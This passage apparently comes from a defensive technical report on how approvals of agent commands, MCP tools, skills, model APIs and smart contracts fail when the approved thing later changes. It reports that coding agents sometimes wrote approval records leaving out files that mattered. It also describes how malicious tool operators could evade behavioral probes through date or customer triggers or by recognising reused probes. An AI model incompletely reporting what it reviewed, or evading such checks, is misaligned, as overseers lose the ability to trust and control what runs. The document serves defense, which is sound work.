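- One recommended pages from Amazon's documentation for its cloud service. Its average distance from the original answers was 0.10 after a day and reached 1.00, the maximum, by day 55. Two other tools on the same server didn't change at all.
- Three changed after the researchers reinstalled their servers at the same version numbers. The servers used a package that accepted a wide range of versions of another package, and the wording of some error messages changed.

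The last three changed through a transitive dependency, just as the website did when a new version of `color-names` came out. Chen and colleagues think the documentation tool changed because of the online service it gets its answers from, but they did not identify what had changed there. They found no evidence that any of the seven changes was malicious.

An eighth tool, which lists the folders it may open, gave a different answer after somebody renamed a folder on the researchers' own computer. This change was harmless, and the researchers left the tool out of their count.

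They later applied their simpler comparison to the final round of answers, with at most 32 probes per tool. It refused only three of the seven changed tools and accepted the other four, three of which had a single probe each. Refusing all seven would not have been ideal either, because a weather tool that fails a check whenever the weather changes is useless. Behavioral testing suits tools that should always give the same answer to the same input, such as a unit converter. For a tool that reports news, prices or search results, someone must first decide which parts of an answer should stay the same.

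### What random questions miss

Suppose a service misbehaves on 1% of inputs, chosen at random. The chance that 64 random probes all miss those inputs is `0.99^64`, or about 53%. Even if one probe hits such an input, the wrong answer raises the average distance by at most 1/64, or about 0.016, far below the cutoff of 0.17. The check would almost certainly accept the service.

A stricter rule would be to refuse a tool after a single wrong answer. With that rule, 299 random probes would catch this service 95% of the time. But the rule works only for tools that always give the same answer to the same question, and 16 of the 59 real tools did not.

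Chen and colleagues ran into the same limit. In a further test, they altered tools to give wrong answers on one input in twenty. Their check accepted 14 of the 22 altered tools they ran on their own machines, even when it used every recorded probe. They designed sharper versions of the check that would have rejected these tools, but only after seeing the results.

An attacker also has no reason to choose at random which inputs trigger misbehavior. A service that misbehaves only after a certain date will pass every earlier probe. It could also misbehave only for certain customers, as the malicious code in `event-stream` activated only in Copay. The code from polyfill.io targeted users by device and time of day, so even tests from the right kind of phone could have missed it at the wrong hour.

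Keeping the probes secret helps against an attacker who has to decide in advance which inputs to answer correctly. But a remote operator sees every input it receives, so if a client keeps reusing the same 512 probes, the operator can learn to recognize them and answer those correctly. Chen and colleagues don't claim that their check protects against this.

Comparing replies could not have exposed `postmark-mcp`, because its replies were the same whether or not it sent a hidden copy of the email. Testing such a tool would also involve sending real email unless the operator provided a safe test account, and the operator could turn off the hidden copies for that account.

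### Is an API still serving the same model?

Many remote services are language models. A company might spend months testing a model for a task, approve it, and then call it by name through an *API*, the interface programs use to send requests to a service. The provider might later compress the model to save money, change its settings or serve a different model under the same name. Replies to the same prompt normally vary from call to call, so a single unfamiliar answer doesn't show that anything has changed.

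In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) send the same prompts to an API and to a trusted copy of the model, collect several replies to each, and calculate whether the two sets of replies differ by more than chance would explain. In 2024 they tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. The replies from 11 of them differed measurably from those of the versions Meta had published. The test doesn't reveal why, and compression or a software bug could explain a difference without any intent to deceive.

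This method requires a trusted copy of the model. Anyone with enough computing power can run their own copy of an open-weight model like Llama, but not of a model whose developer keeps it private. Users of a private model can save its replies on the day they approve it and compare later replies with them. This can detect a change, but it can't show whether the provider was serving the advertised model when they approved it.

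Other tests Chen and colleagues describe try to identify which of several known models is answering, or to verify the computation behind a reply. Researchers have found ways to fool such tests. In one study Chen and colleagues cite, an adapted model passed for a different one when an auditor examined its replies.

A provider could also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. If it did so for one request in ten, the average difference between the API and the trusted copy would be a tenth as large, and ProbeID's formula would require 100 times as many probes. Tests for language models face a similar problem.

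Whether a detected change matters depends on what the company approved. A newer model might do the same job better, which would please many customers. But if a company approved the model because it refused certain requests, a small change in those refusals could matter much more than a general improvement in its writing.

### Proof from the hardware

*Remote attestation* identifies the software that is running instead of testing how it behaves. Some processors from Intel and AMD, and some AI chips from Nvidia, can run programs in an isolated area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. A caller can ask for evidence of what is running there:

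1. The caller sends the server a random number.
2. The hardware computes a digest of the software it loaded into the isolated area. It signs the digest and the random number with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
3. The caller checks the signature. The random number shows that the server didn't reuse an old answer.
4. The caller compares the digest with that of the software it approved. If they match, it sends its request over an encrypted connection that ends inside the isolated area.

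This gives the caller of a remote service roughly what the digest of `deploy.sh` gave the developer. It also covers the cases that probes miss. A hidden instruction telling the link checker to start copying pages on a certain date would have to be in the approved software already, where a careful reviewer could find it, because adding it later would change the digest.

Apple uses this approach for Private Cloud Compute, the servers it introduced in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers. Apple publishes digests of the servers' software, and a device sends its data only to servers that prove they are running a published version. Outside researchers can also inspect the software.

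A matching digest shows only that the software is the same, so someone still needs to have read the code and confirmed that the digest belongs to it. The digest also doesn't cover instructions the software gets from elsewhere. If the link checker loads its rules from a database or passes pages to another company's service, the operator can change what happens to those pages without changing the digest. A beacon causes the same problem for someone who checks only a proxy's own code.

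The caller also has to trust the chip. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack in which they attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and recovered the keys that an Intel machine used for attestation. Somebody with those keys can make an ordinary computer appear to be running approved software in an isolated area. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which chip makers generally do not promise to protect against. In a rug pull the attacker is the operator, who has that access if they own the server. Attestation is more convincing if the service runs in a large cloud company's data center, where the operator would need help from the company's staff to get to the machine.

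Few users of MCP tools can get this kind of evidence today, because the protocol doesn't require servers to provide it. Using it would also take regular work, because every bug fix changes the digest. If the operator of the link checker updated it weekly, somebody would have to review and approve new software every week or let the client accept whatever the operator published.

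## What did the person or program that approved actually verify?

A safe approval depends on several facts, and an overseer has usually checked only some of them. When the developer approves `sh ./deploy.sh`, all of these need to be true:

1. The prompt shows the command that the assistant's software will run.
2. The command names the script the developer has in mind, rather than another file with a similar name.
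3. The path `./deploy.sh` leads to the text the developer read.
4. That text includes everything that will run, or the developer has also read whatever it calls.
5. All of this is still true when the command runs.

The developer opened the file and confirmed that the path led to those twelve lines at that moment. Reading them would also have revealed a call to another script. The developer assumed the rest. The approval depends on all of these facts, so a single false one can let through an action that the overseer would have refused, even if somebody checked the others carefully.

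| What the overseer relies on | A case in which it was false |
|---|---|
| The display matches the request | Bybit's signers saw an ordinary transfer on a web page and signed something else |
| The request names the intended target | Businesses installed `postmark-mcp`, which did not come from Postmark |
| The name leads to the reviewed content | Socket's staff reviewed one version of a module and connected another |
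| That content includes everything that will run | `event-stream` 3.3.6 brought in a second package |
| All of this stays true | Tornado Cash voters approved an address, and the attacker then replaced the code there |

Some cases belong in more than one row. The `event-stream` attack also fits the last row, because the second package became malicious only with a later update.

### Bybit, February 2025

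The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept much of its ether in a *cold wallet*, one whose keys stay offline. The wallet was a smart contract designed by a company named Safe. It was a *multisignature* wallet, which pays out only after several people have signed, and Bybit required at least three. On 21 February 2025, thieves stole more than $1.4 billion when the signers set out to make a routine transfer of some funds to a wallet for everyday use.

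The attackers started by compromising the laptop of a developer at Safe and taking over the developer's cloud sessions, which let them avoid a second login check, Safe reported, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). They then altered a script on the web page where Safe's customers prepare and sign transactions. The security firm Sygnia, investigating for Bybit, found traces of the altered script in saved browser data. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that the attackers removed the script from Safe's servers two minutes after the theft. Bybit said that neither Sygnia nor a second firm, Verichains, had found any sign of a break-in on Bybit's own systems.

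Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed what the script did. The page worked normally for Safe's other customers. When one of Bybit's signers was about to approve a transaction, the script replaced the transaction's details just before they reached the signer's wallet software or device. After the signer approved, the script restored the original details on the page, so the next signer also saw an ordinary transfer.

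Rivas and colleagues infer from the script that the web page displayed the intended transfer. They don't know which devices the signers used, so they can only describe what different signing devices would have displayed. Some require *blind signing*, in which the user approves a message without seeing its contents in readable form. Others list the message's fields, so a signer using one could have noticed an unfamiliar destination address, an amount of zero, and an operation code of 1 where an ordinary transfer has 0. But most of the message was a long string of digits and letters, and Bybit had signed a legitimate transaction with the same operation code on 14 January.

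The code 1 stands for `DELEGATECALL`, so the signers had told their wallet to run the attackers' contract on the wallet's own data. Rivas and colleagues and Verichains' *Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hot Wallet Exploit* describe what happened next:

1. At 14:13:35 UTC the attackers sent the signed message to the wallet. Anybody may do this once a message has enough signatures.
2. The wallet was a proxy, so it ran Safe's genuine implementation. That code compared the signatures with the message and found that they matched.
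3. Safe's code then ran the attackers' contract on the wallet's storage. The function it called was named `transfer`, like the usual function for moving tokens, but it overwrote the address of the wallet's implementation.
4. Every later call to the wallet ran the attackers' code. They tested it by moving about $90 worth of a dollar-linked token, then took 401,346.76 ether.

The wallet kept its implementation address in slot 0, but a standard ERC-1967 slot would not have helped, because code run through `DELEGATECALL` can write to any of the wallet's storage slots.

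Safe's contract correctly verified that enough authorized people had signed this exact message, and it would have rejected the message if anyone had changed any field afterward. Syed, Khan and Akrama (2026) point out in *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* that a European rule for electronic payments requires something similar. The code that authorizes a payment must be specific to the amount and the payee, and must stop working if either changes. Bybit's signatures were already tightly bound to the message, but the signers had misunderstood it, so a stricter binding would have made no difference.

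Requiring three signatures didn't help much either. It protects an exchange against one dishonest employee or one stolen key, but all three signers relied on the same web page, so altering one script was enough to deceive them all. A signer who had worked out the message's meaning on a separate device could have stopped the theft.

Safe has since made its servers reject a proposed transaction whose signature doesn't match its details, which would have blocked the exchange of details between signers. Rivas and colleagues also suggest that Bybit could have used a simpler wallet contract that couldn't run arbitrary code. Its messages would have been easier to read, and it couldn't have carried out the attackers' message.

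Auditors had examined the wallet contract Bybit used but not the page where people approved transactions, according to *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026). The study attributes 71% of the money lost to cryptocurrency attacks in 2025 to methods such as phishing and stolen keys, which an audit of contract code would not catch. The Bybit theft accounts for much of the 2025 figure, but the share was 66% in 2023 and 75% in 2024.

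The Bybit hack was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record until October 2026, when thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. Matthews (2026) reports in *World's biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack* that the attackers may have entered through a software engineer's laptop and eventually gained the ability to approve withdrawals. Syed and colleagues note that Binance had found no evidence that anyone stole its private keys. If that early account is right, the signatures were probably genuine here too. A signing program can verify that a request comes from an authorized service without checking whether a customer asked for the withdrawal.

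### What people check before they sign

In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) asked 50 wallet users, three-quarters of whom had used a wallet for more than a year, what they look at in a signature request. The most common answers were the amount (78%) and the recipient's address (71%). More said they trust a familiar wallet or brand (64%) than rely on the contract's data (32%), and Bybit's signers were also looking at a familiar page.

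In a second study, 30 people looked at eight imitation signing screens and decided whether they would sign.

| Request | Would sign |
|---|---|
| Ordinary permission to spend tokens | 13 of 30 |
| Unlimited permission to spend tokens | 12 of 30 |
| Suspicious contract | 13 of 30 |
| Phishing | 12 of 30 |

These participants were no better than chance at separating the dangerous requests from the ordinary one. They were also cautious about harmless requests, perhaps because none of them had wanted to make any of these transactions. A person who has just clicked "exchange" on a website expects a request and is probably more willing to sign it.

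Qin and Duan then built a tool that translates requests into plain language and warns about risky ones. In a test with 128 people, those who used it identified risky requests more accurately than those with an ordinary wallet screen, and found the task less tiring. But the translation helps only if the attacker doesn't control the software that produces it. A plain-language summary on Safe's altered page could have described the ordinary transfer.

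### Looking up a contract's code

Suppose Maya's wallet displays the router's address correctly and she wants to know what code is behind it. She would normally use a block explorer, such as Etherscan for Ethereum or BscScan for Binance Smart Chain. Wang and colleagues compared these two explorers with their own record of 83,085 upgraded contracts.

The explorers did not recognize 64,273 of the upgraded contracts (77%) as upgraded. They showed only part of the code that another 724 used. They showed the wrong code for 319, all on Ethereum. Upgradehub, a website that tracks changes to contracts, had no upgrade history for 78,644.

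Explorers mostly look for the common design, one proxy with one implementation, so they tend to miss contracts that use several implementations at once or keep the address somewhere unusual. They must also have missed at least 6,143 upgraded contracts that followed a standard, because only 58,130 kept their implementation address outside the standard slots. Many of the contracts are copies of one another, so the 77% is a better measure of how many addresses the explorers got wrong than of how many projects.

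One of the contracts shown with the wrong code is `SolidlyProxy`. It stores one address in the standard ERC-1967 slot but runs the code at another address, which it stores in a custom slot. Etherscan prioritizes the standard slot, so it displayed code that the contract never ran. Wang and colleagues describe this as deception. A more innocent explanation, given in a comment in the contract, is that the developers filled the standard slot so that Etherscan would list the contract's functions. In either case, Maya could not reliably learn from the displayed code what would happen to her tokens.

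This error affects only people careful enough to look up the code. Watching for later changes can't fix it, because what Maya reads is already wrong when she reads it.

### Cursor and OpenClaw

A coding assistant can show the user an accurate approval prompt but store an approval that omits most of what the prompt showed. Cursor let users read the command in an MCP configuration before accepting it, but it tied their approval to the configuration's entry without recording the command. If the command was later replaced, Cursor ran the replacement each time the user opened the project.

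According to Check Point Research's *CVE-2025-54136*, the security company reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix on 29 July without mentioning the flaw in the release notes. Cursor now shows a new prompt after any change to a configuration, even an added space. MITRE's official record listed no known attacks when it came out that August.

Comparing the whole text is crude, because even a harmless added space triggers a new prompt, but it means Cursor doesn't need rules for which edits matter. The comparison covers only the configuration, so if the approved command starts a program by name, that program can presumably be updated without a new prompt.

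One of several failures OpenClaw's maintainers had to deal with in March 2026 involved the approval prompt. It could show only an inner command, such as `jq --version`, while OpenClaw passed that command to another program that might do something else, according to GitHub's *Node-host approvals could show misleading shell payloads instead of the executed argv*. Even a user who read the prompt carefully would not have seen the full command they were approving.

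The other failures involved scripts that changed after approval. After the two fixes that GitLab described, GitHub's *Unrecognized script runners could bypass system.run approval integrity* named two more programs, `tsx` and `jiti`, whose scripts OpenClaw had not been checking. Each fix extended a list of known programs, and each time somebody found a program missing from the list.

GitHub's *Unbound interpreter and runtime commands could bypass node-host approval integrity* (2026) explains that before version 2026.3.11, OpenClaw accepted approvals for some commands even when it could not tell which file they would run. It now refuses such a command unless it can identify exactly one local file and bind the approval to it. This inconveniences users when a command uses an unfamiliar script runner, but it closes a gap that previously went unnoticed.

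According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the approval record now includes the folder, the exact command and its inputs, any environment settings, the program's location where applicable, and the one file. The documentation calls the file check "best-effort" and warns that it does not cover every way a program can load code.

OpenClaw's standing approvals contain less information. A rule can specify a program and its inputs, as in `python3 safe.py`, but not the contents of `safe.py`.

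### All the files that a run reads

Hossen studied how much an approval misses when it covers only one of several files. A run's authority set consists of the file the overseer sees and every repository file it references, directly or indirectly. A run may not read all of these files, for example if it skips an optional step.

A binding is *sound* if it covers the whole authority set, and *exact* if it also covers nothing else. Suppose that, in a repository of 200 files, `deploy.sh` calls `upload.sh` and reads `settings.txt`.

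| Files in the binding | Sound? | Exact? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| `deploy.sh` | No | No | An edit to `upload.sh` goes unnoticed |
| `deploy.sh`, `upload.sh`, `settings.txt` | Yes | Yes | Only a relevant edit ends the approval |
| All 200 | Yes | No | Correcting a typo in the instructions ends the approval |

Some tools load every file in a folder. A sound binding for such a tool also has to cover the list of files, because otherwise somebody could add a new file without changing any of the old ones.

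Hossen searched GitHub for files that people might be asked to approve, such as deployment instructions, and drew up authority sets for 30 of them, partly with a script. Checking every reference by hand left eight sets unchanged. Twelve needed corrections, and Hossen dropped the other ten, including seven that could not be completed. The 20 remaining sets had between 2 and 44 files, with a median of 5. A developer answering a prompt is unlikely to do better than a researcher who had plenty of time and still could not complete seven of the 30 sets.

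### How often the other files change

Of the 542 commits that changed a file in the authority set, 296 left the approved file unchanged, and these came from 15 of the 20 repositories. The share varied greatly by kind of task. It was 145 of 184 relevant commits where a deployment reads its settings from other files, but only 1 of 24 where one file generates the others, since the generator and its output usually change together.

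When Hossen repeatedly drew new samples from the 20 repositories, the overall share was between 35.6% and 70.6% in 95% of the samples. Hossen chose repositories whose approved file leads to other files, so the share doesn't apply to standalone scripts.

A standing approval bound to the authority set would have expired at each of the 542 relevant commits, about one in ten of the 5,251 in the repositories' history. At that rate, the overseer of a project with 50 commits a week would get about five new approval requests a week. An approval bound only to the approved file would have required 246 new requests over the whole history, and the other 296 changes would have gone through under the old approval. A rule that matches only the text of a command would have required no new requests.

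The one-in-ten rate is also an average across very different tasks. It was 2% for repositories where the approved file is a set of rules for judging changes, and 47% for those where one automated step calls another. A developer might accept a rate of 2% but turn off the protection at 47%. Hossen counted any change to a file's bytes, including a reworded comment, and did not estimate how many of the 542 changes would have altered an overseer's decision.

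A public repository has a file of rules for which changes need a person's approval, and a second file sets the required number of approvers. In a demonstration on a private copy, Hossen edited one line of the second file so that high-risk changes needed no approvers instead of one. A check of the rules file alone found nothing wrong because that file hadn't changed, but a check of both files rejected the edit.

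### Asking an agent to list the files

A coding agent has often already read the repository, so it seems like a good candidate to name the authority set. In June 2026, Hossen tested this with Claude Code and Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Each agent had to review four tasks and write an approval record containing a digest of the relevant files. Three of the tasks involved several files and one involved a single file. Hossen ran each agent on each task eight times and excluded two runs in which the agent had looked at a file list from an earlier stage of the research.

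In 59 of the remaining 62 runs, the record covered every file it should have. In 24 it covered only those files, and in most of the others it also included harmless extras, such as documentation from the same folder.

One of the three failures would have done no damage, because the agent had written the file paths in the wrong format and any check would have rejected its digest. The other two came from Claude Code on a task that used Terraform. The records from those two runs covered five workflow files but none of the 42 Terraform files that determine what the deployment creates, even though the agent's own summary in both runs mentioned that the workflow uses Terraform.

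The Terraform task produced five different sets of files in 16 runs. Codex named the right 43 files every time, while Claude Code, starting from identical files and instructions, named four different sets in eight runs. A single run per task would have missed this disagreement. The test may have been harder than a real project in one respect, because the copy the agents received lacked the file that connects the workflow to the Terraform folder. Newer models might also be more consistent. The test covered only four tasks, so 59 out of 62 isn't a general success rate.

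The agents were also poor at recognizing when one file was enough. In a separate test, the record had room for only one file, and the agent could write that this was not enough. The agents gave this warning in 44 of 48 runs on the tasks with several files, but also in 15 of 16 runs on the task with a single file. An approval system therefore can't use the warning to identify which tasks need a longer list.

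### Why a correct digest can cover too little

The agents calculated the digest correctly in 61 of the 62 records, including the two that left out every Terraform file. A digest can be correct for the files somebody included in the calculation even if they are the wrong files.

The copy of the Terraform project had 50 files, which can form more than a quadrillion sets. Each set has its own correct digest, and you can't tell from the digest how many files went into it. Only 128 of the sets include all 43 files that the run depends on, and only one of those has no other files.

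Listing the files in the record would help a little. The overseer could see that the list had five entries, and a program could recompute the digest to confirm that those five files had not changed. But the program could not determine that the other 42 files matter without a list from another source, such as Terraform's own record of what it loads.

A complete list of repository files still leaves out anything the run gets from elsewhere. Hossen's definition of the authority set excludes downloaded packages, actions kept in other people's repositories and the current state of cloud services. When the attacker moved the tags of `tj-actions/changed-files`, a complete authority set would have been the same before and after, because no file in the victims' own repositories changed.

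The table below assumes that the system checks its record immediately before the run and that nobody has tampered with the record.

| What the approval fixes | What the check verifies | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| A command's text | The words are the same | The script it runs and everything the script uses |
| A name, such as a package or a tool | The request uses the same name | All the code behind the name |
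| One file, by digest | That file's contents are the same | Other files it reads, downloaded packages and remote services |
| An authority set, by digest | The contents of every file in the set are the same | Any file missing from the set, downloaded packages and remote services |
| A commit | Every file in the repository is the same | Downloaded packages, remote services and anything else from outside the repository |
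| A proxy's address | The call goes to the same contract | The implementation, and any other contract it calls |

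## Can an approval be tied to the exact thing that will run?

When the target is a file, an approval system can tie the approval to its exact contents. For `deploy.sh` the method would work like this:

1. The assistant's software makes a private copy of the script, which nobody else can edit, and computes the copy's digest.
2. It shows the developer the text of that copy. If the developer approves, it stores the digest in the approval record beside the command.
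3. Just before the run, it makes a new private copy of whatever is now at `./deploy.sh` and computes that copy's digest.
4. If the two digests match, it runs the new copy. Otherwise it shows the developer the changed script and asks again.

An easy mistake at the last step is to compare the digests and then run `sh ./deploy.sh`. The system would look up the path again, and somebody could replace the script between the comparison and the lookup, as in the Unix file races. Running the copy that the software has just compared prevents this.

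The copy contains only one file, though. If `deploy.sh` calls `upload.sh`, the shell still reads `upload.sh` from the project folder. The software therefore needs a digest for every file the run will read, and listing those files can be hard, as Hossen's authority sets showed. This is easier for package installers, because they have to find every dependency anyway.

### Lockfiles and pinned commits

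npm's lockfile records a digest for each package as well as its version. In the earlier example, Monday's lockfile would contain `color-names` 1.1.2 and the digest of its files. If the colleague sets up the project on Thursday with `npm ci`, the installer follows the lockfile and ignores version 1.1.3. It stops if the registry sends different files under the old number, or if the lockfile no longer fits the project's configuration file. The more familiar `npm install` may update the lockfile in that situation, so the protection depends partly on which command people type.

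GitHub's automated jobs had no official lockfile until October 2026. The usual advice was to replace an action's tag with a commit's digest, and GitHub has let administrators require this since August 2025 (GitHub, 2025). Such pinning protected some users of `tj-actions/changed-files` in the 2025 attack.

*GitHub Actions の lockfile対応* (songmu, 2026) describes two drawbacks of pinning by hand. Long digests are unpleasant to write and read, and they fix only the actions that a project names itself. If a pinned action uses another action by its tag, whoever controls that tag can still change what runs. In March 2026, GitHub announced plans for a lockfile that would also cover these nested actions (GitHub, 2026).

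GitHub (2026) released a preview on 14 October and GitHub (2026) made the feature generally available two weeks later. van Kemenade (2026), in *Lock your GitHub Actions*, shows how it changes a real project. The file that describes the job used to refer to an action like this:

`actions/checkout@3d3c42e5aac5ba805825da76410c181273ba90b1`

The workflow file now contains the readable reference `actions/checkout@v7.0.1`, and a separate lockfile maps its tag to the same commit. Once a team adds a job to the lockfile, GitHub requires an entry for every action the job uses, including nested ones, and runs the recorded commit even if somebody moves the tag. The lockfile also records numeric IDs for the action's owner and repository, presumably so that GitHub can tell if somebody else takes over an abandoned name.

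A lockfile can still leave gaps. When a job uses an action stored in the project's own repository, the usual reference, `./`, points to the copy on the machine running the job. songmu recommends the new form `$/`, which points to the copy in the commit that started the job and applies that commit's lockfile. The lockfile lists only actions and shared job descriptions, so if a locked action downloads a program while it runs, it may get a different program next week.

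van Kemenade added a job that fails if the lockfile is out of date. That job installs the checking program by its version tag, `v0.4.1`, so the check itself depends on a reference that the lockfile doesn't cover.

The commit digests in this lockfile use SHA-1, an older method than SHA-256. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 digest. Their technique requires preparing both files in advance, so it wouldn't help an outsider replace someone else's finished code. A dishonest author, however, could in principle submit one version for review and then switch to the other. Git now detects files made with the known technique.

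Many projects still refer to an action by its tag, which *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks* (Trent, 2026) calls "the common pattern".

### Releases that the publisher cannot change

A publisher can also give up the ability to change a release. GitHub's *Immutable releases are now generally available* (2025) describes an option that stops anyone from editing a release's files or moving its tag. According to GitHub's documentation, nobody can reuse the tag name even if the publisher deletes the release.

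Immutable releases protect even users who don't know about lockfiles, but only if the publisher turns immutability on. Older releases can still be changed unless the publisher republishes them, according to GitHub's *Releases now support immutability in public preview* (2025). Immutability also doesn't suit a tag such as `v45`, which many publishers move to each new release in the series. A project that refers to `v45` needs a lockfile to avoid running new releases without review.

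### What a signature or a build record proves

A digital signature on a package shows that someone with the publisher's secret key signed those exact bytes. *Build provenance* is a signed record of how a package was made, including which repository and automated job produced it. GitHub's *Artifact Attestations is generally available* (2024) introduced a tool for creating these records, which it described as "an unforgeable link between artifacts and their build process".

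Both prove where something came from. Neither shows that it is harmless, or that it is the version somebody reviewed. An approval that accepts anything with the publisher's valid signature is a standing approval of every future release, while an approval that contains a digest accepts one release only. The difference matters in three of the attacks described earlier:

| Attack | Would an earlier digest have kept the code out? | Would a proof of origin have kept it out? |
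|---|---|---|
| `event-stream`, 2018 | Yes | No, because the new maintainer was authorized |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Yes | Probably, because the attackers published with a stolen token |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Yes | No, because the official pipeline built and signed it |

The first column applies only if nobody updated the digest. A team that accepted each new version without reading it would have replaced the old digest with the malicious version's. A proof of origin is a poor replacement for a digest, but adding it gives the team some reason to reject an update that did not come from the project's usual pipeline.

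### A proxy's code and its storage

Ethereum makes it easy to compute a contract's digest. An instruction named `EXTCODEHASH` gives any contract the digest of the code at any address. Suppose Maya's wallet stores the digest of the code at R when she approves the router. The administrator puts the new code at V2 and then upgrades the router from V1 to V2. With invented digests, the result looks like this:

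| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the code at R | `7c41…` | `7c41…` |
| Implementation address in R's storage | V1 | V2 |
| Digest of the code at V1 | `09ae…` | `09ae…` |
| Digest of the code at V2 | `e35b…` | `e35b…` |

Only the address in R's storage has changed, and the digest of R's code doesn't cover storage. A wallet that compares the code at R with its record will find a match and let Maya's tokens go to V2. Storing the digest of V1's code as well doesn't help if the wallet just checks V1 again, because the old code is still there. The wallet has to look up which implementation R uses now and compare the digest of the code at that address with the one it stored for V1.

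A wallet can get the address from a *node*, a computer that keeps a copy of the blockchain. But the upgrade might reach the blockchain after the wallet checks and before Maya's exchange runs. To close that gap, a contract must check the address inside her transaction. Ethereum has no instruction for reading another contract's storage slots, so the checking contract would have to call a function on R, perhaps named `implementation`, that returns the address.

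Whether the result is reliable depends on where that function is. If it is part of the proxy's own code, the checking contract can first verify that code's digest and so know that the function reads the slot. If the proxy has no such function, its fallback code passes the call to the implementation, and a malicious V2 could return the address V1. ERC-1967 specifies the slot but doesn't require a proxy to provide a function for reading it.

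A contract can also verify a *storage proof*, a chain of digests that connects the value in a slot to the digest of a recent block. This works with any proxy, but it proves only what the slot contained at the end of an earlier block. It would not detect an upgrade made since then, including one made earlier in the same block as Maya's exchange.

When the proxy does have its own `implementation` function, Maya's transaction can carry out these steps:

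1. Compare the digest of the code at R with the approved one.
2. Call `implementation` on R and compare the digest of the code at the returned address.
3. Call `swap`.

Ethereum runs transactions one at a time, so the administrator's upgrade must happen either before step 1, in which case the check detects it, or after step 3. If a comparison fails, the network undoes everything the transaction did, but Maya still pays a fee.

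If a separate contract ran these steps, the router would treat that contract as the caller and try to take the tokens from it instead of from Maya. EIP-7702 can avoid this by letting Maya's own account run the checking code and then make the call from her usual address.

Even a perfect check inside her transaction protects only the transactions she sends. If somebody else starts a transaction in which V2 uses her leftover allowance of 9,900 tokens, her checking code never runs. To prevent this, the token contract would have to compare the router's code with the approved version on every withdrawal, and the ERC-20 standard has no such step. A small allowance protects her better here than any digest because it limits how much V2 can take.

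### Signed tool definitions

A client can apply the same method to the tool definitions it receives from an MCP server. In June 2025, Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, proposed that a tool's provider should sign its definition, including its name, description, inputs and outputs, version number and permissions. The client verifies the signature, asks the user to approve the tool, and stores the version number and a digest of the definition. When it receives the definition again, it responds according to what has changed:

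| What the client receives | What it does |
|---|---|
| An invalid signature | Rejects the tool |
| The same version and the same digest | Continues without asking |
| The same version with a different digest | Reports the change and asks again |
| A newer version | Asks for a new approval |
| An older version | Follows a policy, which may allow it, warn or block it |

This would affect several of the earlier situations. Somebody who bought the link checker's domain could not sign a new definition without the provider's key. An operator who reworded the description to extract more information from the model would trigger a new approval prompt.

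But if the link checker's operator changes only the code on the server, the client receives the same version and digest and continues without asking. Bhatt and colleagues would require a new signed version for every change to a tool's functionality. A careful provider would follow that rule, but the client can't enforce it, and in a rug pull the provider is the attacker. Bhatt and colleagues also suggest including a digest of the service's *API contract*, a machine-readable description of the requests it accepts and the replies it gives. This would detect a new input field, but not a change to the code that leaves the contract the same.

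### Binding a skill to everything it uses

AI agents also use *skills*, which are folders of instructions and files for doing a particular job. A skill can bring in other skills, packages and remote services, so a digest of the folder can leave out most of what runs.

*Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a skill that pays invoices. A user authorizes it to make one payment to a specific supplier. The skill relies on a helper skill, `bank-wire`, without fixing the version. The helper moves from version 2.1 to 2.2, which sends data to an analytics company and changes the recipient of the payment. The main skill's folder is unchanged, and its signature is still valid.

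Their system, ClosureBound, ties the approval to a graph. The graph has a node for every instruction file, package, skill, tool, AI model and service that could affect the action, and a link for every way in which one of them uses another. Apart from some extra steps for components that depend on each other in a loop, the system computes one digest for the whole graph:

`root = H(first node, sorted node digests, sorted link digests)`

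`H` is a standard hash function such as SHA-256. Sorting the lists keeps the result from depending on the order in which the software found the components. The links matter because two graphs can contain the same components but connect them differently. For example, a skill that calls a package through a helper with restricted permissions is safer than one that calls the same package directly, but a plain list of files wouldn't show the difference.

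The approval record also limits what the skill may do, for example by fixing the recipient and the maximum amount. The system resolves the whole graph again just before the action takes effect. If anything in the graph has changed, or the system can't identify a component exactly, the old approval doesn't apply.

Zhu and Wang wrote 40 test cases, 32 unsafe and eight harmless, and compared ClosureBound with versions that lacked some of its checks:

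| What the version checked | Unsafe actions it allowed, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| The skill's description of itself | 32 |
| The identity of the main skill | 26 |
| Everything the skill uses, once, at loading | 20 |
| The action's effect, just before it happens | 16 |
| Everything used and the effect, without a final recheck | 8 |
| ClosureBound | 0 |

None of the versions blocked a harmless action. The counts are so regular because Zhu and Wang designed the cases in groups of four around particular mechanisms, then removed those mechanisms. They warn against treating the counts as a measure of accuracy. Still, the table shows that none of the partial checks is enough by itself. The median time for a complete evaluation was 0.12 milliseconds, but this excludes reading files, finding packages and contacting services, which would take most of the time in practice. Zhu and Wang have not released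 their implementation, so other researchers can't repeat the tests.

They also examined 549 public skills, 19 from Anthropic's collection and 530 from OpenAI's. Of the 526 that came with extra files, only 21 named every one of those files in their main instructions. In 67 skills, all from OpenAI's collection, the instructions linked to files outside the skill's own folder. No skill had a field listing its dependencies, and the format doesn't define one. Software therefore can't build the graph by reading the main file alone. The figures don't measure how many skills would run unapproved code, because an agent may also load a file that the instructions don't name exactly. A system that refuses whatever it can't identify would probably refuse many current skills until someone listed their dependencies.

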